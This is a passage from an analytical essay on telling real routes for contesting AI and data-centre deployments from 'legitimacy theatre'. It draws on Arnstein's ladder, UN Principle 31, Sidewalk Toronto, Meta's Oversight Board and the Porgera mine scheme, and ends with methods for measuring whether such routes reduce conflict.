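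Abrams warns that monitoring local opposition while the Justice Department calls Elon Musk's company xAI vital to national security risks confirming people's distrust. The Counter Extremism Project gives a similar warning. If police treat everyone at a zoning meeting as a suspect, peaceful campaigners have reason to stay away, and the few dangerous people become harder to pick out.

Abrams's article includes no reply from the agencies, but there is a case for some monitoring. The FBI says it disrupted a plot in June to attack a sporting event at the White House with explosive drones. An affidavit alleges that one suspect had been in contact with a group that complained, among other things, about data centres using up communities' water. Small utilities and contractors also have little security of their own and depend on warnings from the police. The alleged plot is a reason to watch that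 suspect and perhaps that group, but not to collect the names of people who spoke against a rezoning.

A police department could put the limit in writing. For instance, officers could read public posts about a hearing to plan security, but open a file on a person only if a post or tip met one of the Counter Extremism Project's criteria. They would delete all other posts and tips after the hearing. An elected body would then publish how many files police had opened and how many led to charges.

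Such a rule would not cover private monitoring. The Soufan Center collects social media posts, and Data Center Watch tracks opposition groups and sells detailed reports on what it calls the political risks of data centre projects. Both rely largely on material that people chose to make public. But a resident who joins a campaign against a substation may not expect a company to include her group in a report that the developer can buy.

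## Telling a working route from legitimacy theatre

Legitimacy theatre is a procedure that looks like a chance to contest a decision but cannot change it. A public meeting is theatre if the council has already signed the contract and can no longer refuse the project, even if the officer running the meeting sincerely wants to hear from residents. Outsiders can usually tell theatre from a working route by checking what the procedure has the power to do and what it has done so far.

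### Sham participation and co-optation

Planners still use a scale that Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, drew from American anti-poverty programmes. She had been the US housing department's chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power residents have over the result:

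- Manipulation and therapy are at the bottom. Officials put residents on committees to win their support, or treat their complaints as personal failings.
- Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein calls them tokenism. Residents can learn about the plan, comment on it or advise, but officials still decide.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are at the top. Residents negotiate decisions jointly, hold most of the seats or run the programme themselves.

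In one of Arnstein's cases, a hospital doctor in Pennsylvania sent a father home with his sick baby, who died that afternoon. The father complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency. The board heard his complaint but treated him as the problem. It invited him to child-care sessions for parents and did not investigate the hospital.

Arnstein meant the ladder to be provocative and admits that it simplifies. It also suits some routes better than others. A benefits claimant, for example, needs an impartial tribunal, and giving claimants most of the seats on it would make it less fair to everyone else.

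The sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in the American South. It defines co-optation as absorbing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability. Formal co-optation gives outsiders public positions and a share of the responsibility but little power, as the Authority did with local farmers' associations. In informal co-optation, an organisation quietly gives real influence to people strong enough to hurt it. The Authority let the region's agricultural colleges and their allies shape its farm programme, which came to favour better-off farmers.

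Real negotiation and token consultation can both happen in one dispute. A residents' panel on a data centre might take the blame for a decision that the council had negotiated with the electricity company. Arnstein also reports that some mayors boasted in private of hiring militant Black leaders to silence them and ruin their credibility. An observer should therefore compare what changed after the panel gave its advice with what changed after a powerful company contacted the council.

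### The eight criteria in Principle 31

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a standard for complaints processes outside the courts. Principle 31 requires such a process to be:

- legitimate, so that the people it is for trust it and somebody answers for its fairness;
- accessible, with help for people who face barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal;
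- predictable, with a known procedure, timetable and range of outcomes;
- equitable, so that complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need;
- transparent about the progress of each case and about its overall performance;
- compatible with internationally recognised human rights;
- a source of continuous learning that helps prevent the same harm from happening again;
- based on dialogue with the people it is for, if a company runs it.

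The official commentary warns that a badly designed process can make a grievance worse by leaving people feeling powerless and disrespected, much as the frustration effect would predict. It also says that a company that is the subject of a complaint can't legitimately decide the outcome alone.

A company can claim to meet all eight criteria because the list doesn't define what would count as failing. The checks below use information that an outsider can look up.

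| Check | Where to look | Sign of a working route | Sign of theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it open before the decision is final? | Dates of contracts, permits and hearings | People are heard before anyone signs | Only details are still open |
| Can the body say no? | Its legal powers and past refusals | It has stopped or changed something | It can only advise, and nobody has to answer |
| Who appoints it? | Rules on selection, pay and dismissal | Outsiders choose members for fixed terms | The deployer picks, pays and can dismiss them |
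| How often does it change a system? | Published changes to rules or software | One case leads to a review of similar ones | Each winner gets a private correction |
| How long does it take? | Typical delay, and what happens meanwhile | The answer comes before the harm is permanent | The system is entrenched by then |
| Do losers get reasons? | A sample of refusals | The reply deals with their argument | Everybody gets the same letter |

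Whether a procedure is theatre depends only on when it happens and whether it has the power to refuse a deployment. A slow tribunal that has company-appointed members and gives no written reasons is a bad route, but it can still change decisions.

A review body that has approved every proposal may have seen only good ones, so its record is hard to interpret. But if an honest reviewer would reject one proposal in ten, the chance of it approving 30 in a row is 0.9^30, or about 4%. A run that long therefore deserves an explanation, such as evidence that applicants withdrew or amended weak proposals beforehand.

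Reasons can also be useless to the people who receive them. Murray-Rust and colleagues adopt David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where the audience can understand and use it.

### Sidewalk Toronto

In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, an agency created by the Canadian, Ontario and city governments, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan a neighbourhood on a 12-acre site called Quayside. Sidewalk Labs belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and wanted to fill the district with sensors and automated services. It held town halls, round tables and design workshops, and later said that more than 21,000 Torontonians had taken part. Fifty years earlier, Arnstein had criticized officials for measuring participation by how many people came to meetings.

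The consultations fail the timing check. They began after the two organisations had signed their first agreement, and the public could see little of the partnership's terms until mid-2018. Residents could comment on timber buildings, heated pavements and data policy, but no meeting had the power to decide whether Sidewalk Labs should plan the district.

Advisers could not block the project either. Saadia Muzaffar, a technology entrepreneur, resigned from Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel in October 2018, complaining that the agency showed little concern for public trust. Later that month the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as a consultant to Sidewalk Labs after learning that other companies in the district might not have to strip identifying details from the data they collected. The plan that followed in June 2019 was more than 1,500 pages long, which made it nominally transparent.

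Waterfront Toronto's own board had the power to refuse. In October 2019 it made Sidewalk Labs drop its plans for a much larger area and its proposed trust for governing urban data. By then the #BlockSidewalk campaign had organised around a leaked plan for the company to take a share of future property taxes, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association had sued. These pressures probably strengthened the board's bargaining position more than the workshops did, though nobody can separate their effects. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty from the pandemic.

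The opposition stayed peaceful throughout. Someone who found the workshops pointless could still go to court, lobby three governments or join a campaign with a real chance of success, so a sham consultation did not leave opponents without other routes.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company created and pays for, reviews decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Software makes many of those decisions. Users must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and the Board then chooses which cases to take. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law, according to the Oversight Board (2024). The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, which Meta may reject but must answer publicly within 60 days.

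The Board can therefore overrule Meta, but it decides very few of the appeals it receives. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions that year, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Summary decisions made up 31 of the 65. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the Board issues these when Meta reverses its decision after the Board selects a case. So in almost half the cases, Meta had reversed itself before the Board ruled. Because the Board selects its cases, its reversal rate can't show how often Meta is wrong.

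Users in Europe have an alternative to the small chance of a binding ruling. They can go to Appeals Centre Europe, where they have a good chance of a ruling, though Meta may ignore it. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of those where it could see the content.

The Board has its own leadership, and its members serve fixed terms. Meta pays through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back committed money if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to commit more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026) reports that Meta cut the funding significantly this year, has signalled more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and may then stop. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Paolo Carozza presents funding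 for the same period as secure. Both accounts can be true, and members who want the Board to survive past 2028 may still feel pressure not to offend its only funder.

How often the Board changes Meta's systems depends on who is counting:

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, August 2025 | Full or partial implementation that published information confirms (107 of 317) | 34% |
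| Oversight Board, same report | The same, plus work in progress and work Meta says it already does | 74% |
| Meta, for the end of 2025 | "Implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" (of 326) | 80% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the last figure. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, says Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's own table from a few months earlier. The lowest figure is the safest to quote, although Meta may have made some changes it hasn't documented publicly.

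Some of those changes were substantial. Meta's software removes every copy of an image that reviewers have added to a bank of rule-breaking images. One reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. The Board urged Meta to recheck any banked image whose removal users often appealed successfully, and Meta built a tool to detect such errors. One appeal therefore protected people who had never appealed, as Principle 31's learning criterion requires. The Board has also begun to review how Meta disables accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the Board raised "serious questions" about due process in that practice.

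Other recommendations have stalled. The Board asked Meta to examine how its January 2025 changes to the rules on hateful conduct might harm LGBT people. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing feasibility, and its *Oversight Board recommendations* table, updated in August 2026, still lists that status. Since January 2026 Meta has also been assessing whether to bar human reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions, a rule most tribunals would consider basic.

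The Board publishes its reasons in the cases it takes, even when the user loses, but nearly all other users' appeals end without a ruling. Carozza has told Platformer that it was always "a little bit of a fiction" that single rulings mattered much. The Board acts as a real court in about 65 decisions a year, but for someone who objects to Meta's rules, it is closer to a petition with a guaranteed reply. Abiri argues that court-like procedure can make a platform's moderation more acceptable without explaining why a private company should have that power over public speech.

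### The remedy scheme at the Porgera mine

The complaints scheme at the Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea, though unrelated to AI, is among the most closely studied attempts to apply Principle 31. In 2011 Human Rights Watch reported that the mine's security guards had gang-raped local women. Barrick Gold, the Canadian company that ran the mine, opened the scheme the following year to compensate women whom its employees had assaulted. A separate association administered it, and claimants received an independent legal adviser.

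About 120 women accepted settlements and in return gave up the right to sue the company over the assaults. The UN human rights office advised in 2013 that companies should avoid such waivers as far as possible, though it found no outright ban on them.

The law school clinics at Columbia and Harvard, in *Righting Wrongs?* (2015), criticised the waiver and the failure to consult survivors properly about the design. Barrick had taken advice from experts and said that open consultation could expose the women. Enodo Rights, a consultancy that Barrick commissioned, judged the design impressive in *Pillar III on the Ground* (2016) but found serious faults in how the scheme worked. Neighbours learned that some women had made claims, and relatives took money from them.

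Eleven women refused the scheme's terms and prepared to sue with the help of EarthRights International, a legal charity. They settled out of court in 2015, and Barrick then made a further payment to the women who had already signed. The company decided what the scheme could offer, and a credible lawsuit changed that when complaints inside the scheme had not. Another useful check is therefore whether people keep the right to seek a remedy elsewhere, because without it the company has less reason to make a fair offer.

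The Porgera scheme was a real but weak route. Claimants won money that many would probably never have got from the local courts, but they had to accept demanding conditions to use it. It also covered only sexual violence, so the families of men whom guards had beaten or shot could not use it. It provides almost no evidence about keeping the peace, because the illegal miners who continued to raid the site were mostly not the people the scheme was for.

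### How long theatre can keep the peace

There is some evidence that a powerless procedure can calm people. The political scientist Rory Truex (2017) showed randomly chosen Chinese internet users the national legislature's online comment pages. Only less educated users with few political connections became more satisfied with the government and came to see it as more responsive. Truex measured opinions just after people saw the pages and didn't follow them through a lost dispute.

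How quickly people recognise theatre depends on how many results they can observe. Suppose residents think there is an 80% chance that hearings are real and objectors win one in five, and a 20% chance that they are theatre and objectors never win. After six straight losses, the chance that the hearings are real is still 51%. After a seventh it falls to 46%, making theatre the likelier explanation. If objectors would win only one real hearing in a hundred, it takes 138 straight losses to reach that point.

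Someone who appeals only once will learn very little about whether a route works, while an advice centre that handles ten cases a month may know within weeks. Legitimacy theatre lasts longest where the people who lose are scattered and nobody publishes the results. A deployer who wants it to last has a reason to keep settlements confidential and advisers underfunded. This is another reason to check a route's rules on confidentiality and its funding for advisers.

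Legitimacy theatre around a single big decision tends to fail on a particular date, such as the day officials publish the plan. Arnstein predicted conflict at the end of Model Cities' planning year, when residents would find that they had attended many meetings and gained only what officials chose to give. About fifteen of the first 75 cities had already agreed to share significant power with residents. In all but one, residents had forced the change, angered partly by earlier sham participation. In New Haven, an official had held "votes" at a meeting of 300 people on questions such as whether they wanted a health clinic. Residents later won a neighbourhood corporation that controlled $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant.

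Most of the pressure Arnstein describes was lawful, such as delegations to Washington and threats to oppose the city's grant. She chose cases that suited her argument and didn't count violent incidents, so her article can't show whether people turn to sabotage when they discover that a process is theatre. But she cites a housing department study that found residents extremely suspicious of the new programme because of how local officials had treated them before. An honest appeals process that opens after a sham one may have to visibly reverse decisions for years before people trust it.

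### The objection that peace serves the deployer

Some critics would reject the aim of preventing resistance, because calm benefits the company that installs a harmful system and the official who bought it. If designers judge a route by how quiet things become, they will prefer legitimacy theatre, because it calms people with little effort. Conflict also gets results. The Model Cities residents won power by being difficult, and British pupils got their grades back by demonstrating.

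The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe gives this objection its philosophical basis in *On the Political* (2005). She argues that conflict between groups is permanent because people hold values that discussion cannot reconcile. Every settlement leaves somebody out, so a society that claims consensus is only hiding its losers. She thinks democracy should turn antagonism, where enemies want to destroy each other, into agonism, where adversaries accept each other's right to fight for their positions.

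Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to the design of AI systems in *Contestable AI by Design*. They reviewed the research and identified five features and six working practices that make a system easier to challenge. The features include explanations, human review and tools for outside scrutiny. One practice is agonistic development, in which the people affected argue with developers about which data to use and how to define success for the model. The argument continues after launch, and any settlement stays provisional. Alfrink and colleagues warn that one-off consultation can become "participation theater". They also want reviewers to have the authority to change decisions, and appellants to be able to find others in the same position.

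Mouffe's argument answers much of the objection, because she doesn't defend violence. She thinks conflict tends to turn violent when people have no legitimate way to express it, which is close to Veilleux-Lepage's claim about closure. She would disagree with anyone who wanted the conflict itself to disappear. A route's designer can accept both points by counting only threats, violence and sabotage as failures, not lawsuits or strikes.

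Designers should also record whether the route corrects errors or changes systems. If threats fell but nothing was corrected, that would suggest the route had only worn people down. The critics are right that, without this second measure, a peaceful record would make the deployer look better than it should.

Endless contestation has drawbacks. Some Model Cities residents were going to three to five meetings a week, which favours people with free evenings. Some questions also need a definite answer, such as whether a station scans faces. A route could settle such questions and still allow challenges by making a decision binding for a fixed period and then reopening it. Alfrink and colleagues present their framework, a synthesis of other people's research, as a starting point for testing.

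People who have no route for complaints sometimes build their own. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, gave workers no good way to warn each other about bad clients, so researchers and workers built Turkopticon, where workers rate clients. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how Turkopticon let workers act together for better jobs.

### Measuring whether a route reduces conflict

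A researcher should choose the outcomes before looking at any data. If she tests twenty independent measures at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will seem to show an effect by luck is about 64%. She might pick violent incidents as the main outcome, and then credible threats, deliberate damage and meetings that the chair had to stop. Whoever classifies the incidents shouldn't know which places had the route.

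An evaluator then needs to compare similar disputes with and without the route. Authorities often open a route after a bad year, and the following year would usually be calmer anyway. The fairest solution is to phase the route in by lottery. If 40 councils want an appeals panel and there is money for 20 this year, drawing lots creates a comparison group that differs only by chance. Where a lottery isn't possible, the evaluator can match disputes by type of project, size of town and amount of earlier trouble.

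The number of disputes she needs depends mostly on how rare the outcome is. If p₁ is the rate without the route and p₂ the rate with it, the number in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a fall in violent incidents from 2% of disputes to 1%, she needs 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 disputes in each group. To detect a fall from 20% to 10% in either disrupted meetings or threats to officials, she needs only about 200 in each group.

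Even 200 may be too few, because disputes before the same council resemble one another. With ten disputes per council and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, both numbers rise by 45%, to about 290 and 3,350. Even if each of the 843 American opposition groups on Data Center Watch's list were a separate dispute, they would supply less than a fifth of the 4,600 disputes needed for the violence study before that adjustment.

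Most evaluations will therefore have to measure disrupted meetings, which are a poor proxy for violence. A council can eliminate disruption by abolishing public comment, so researchers should also count how many people spoke. Measures that calm a meeting may also not deter someone who never attends. Researchers should still report every violent incident, even though there are too few for a statistical test.

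She also has to watch for displacement, where trouble moves somewhere else. Suppose 20 incidents a year occur in the towns that will get a new route, and 20 in neighbouring towns that won't. In the year after it opens, the first group has 12 and the second has 26. The towns with the route now have 54% fewer incidents than their neighbours, but the total has fallen only from 40 to 38. Comparing them with distant towns as well would reveal the displacement.

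Violence and sabotage can also move from one target to another, as the exposure explanation predicts when a decision passes to a different body. Once a site has a fence, for example, attackers may turn to a contractor's unguarded vehicles. The count of incidents should therefore cover everyone connected with the decision, including the company's local staff and the residents who supported it.
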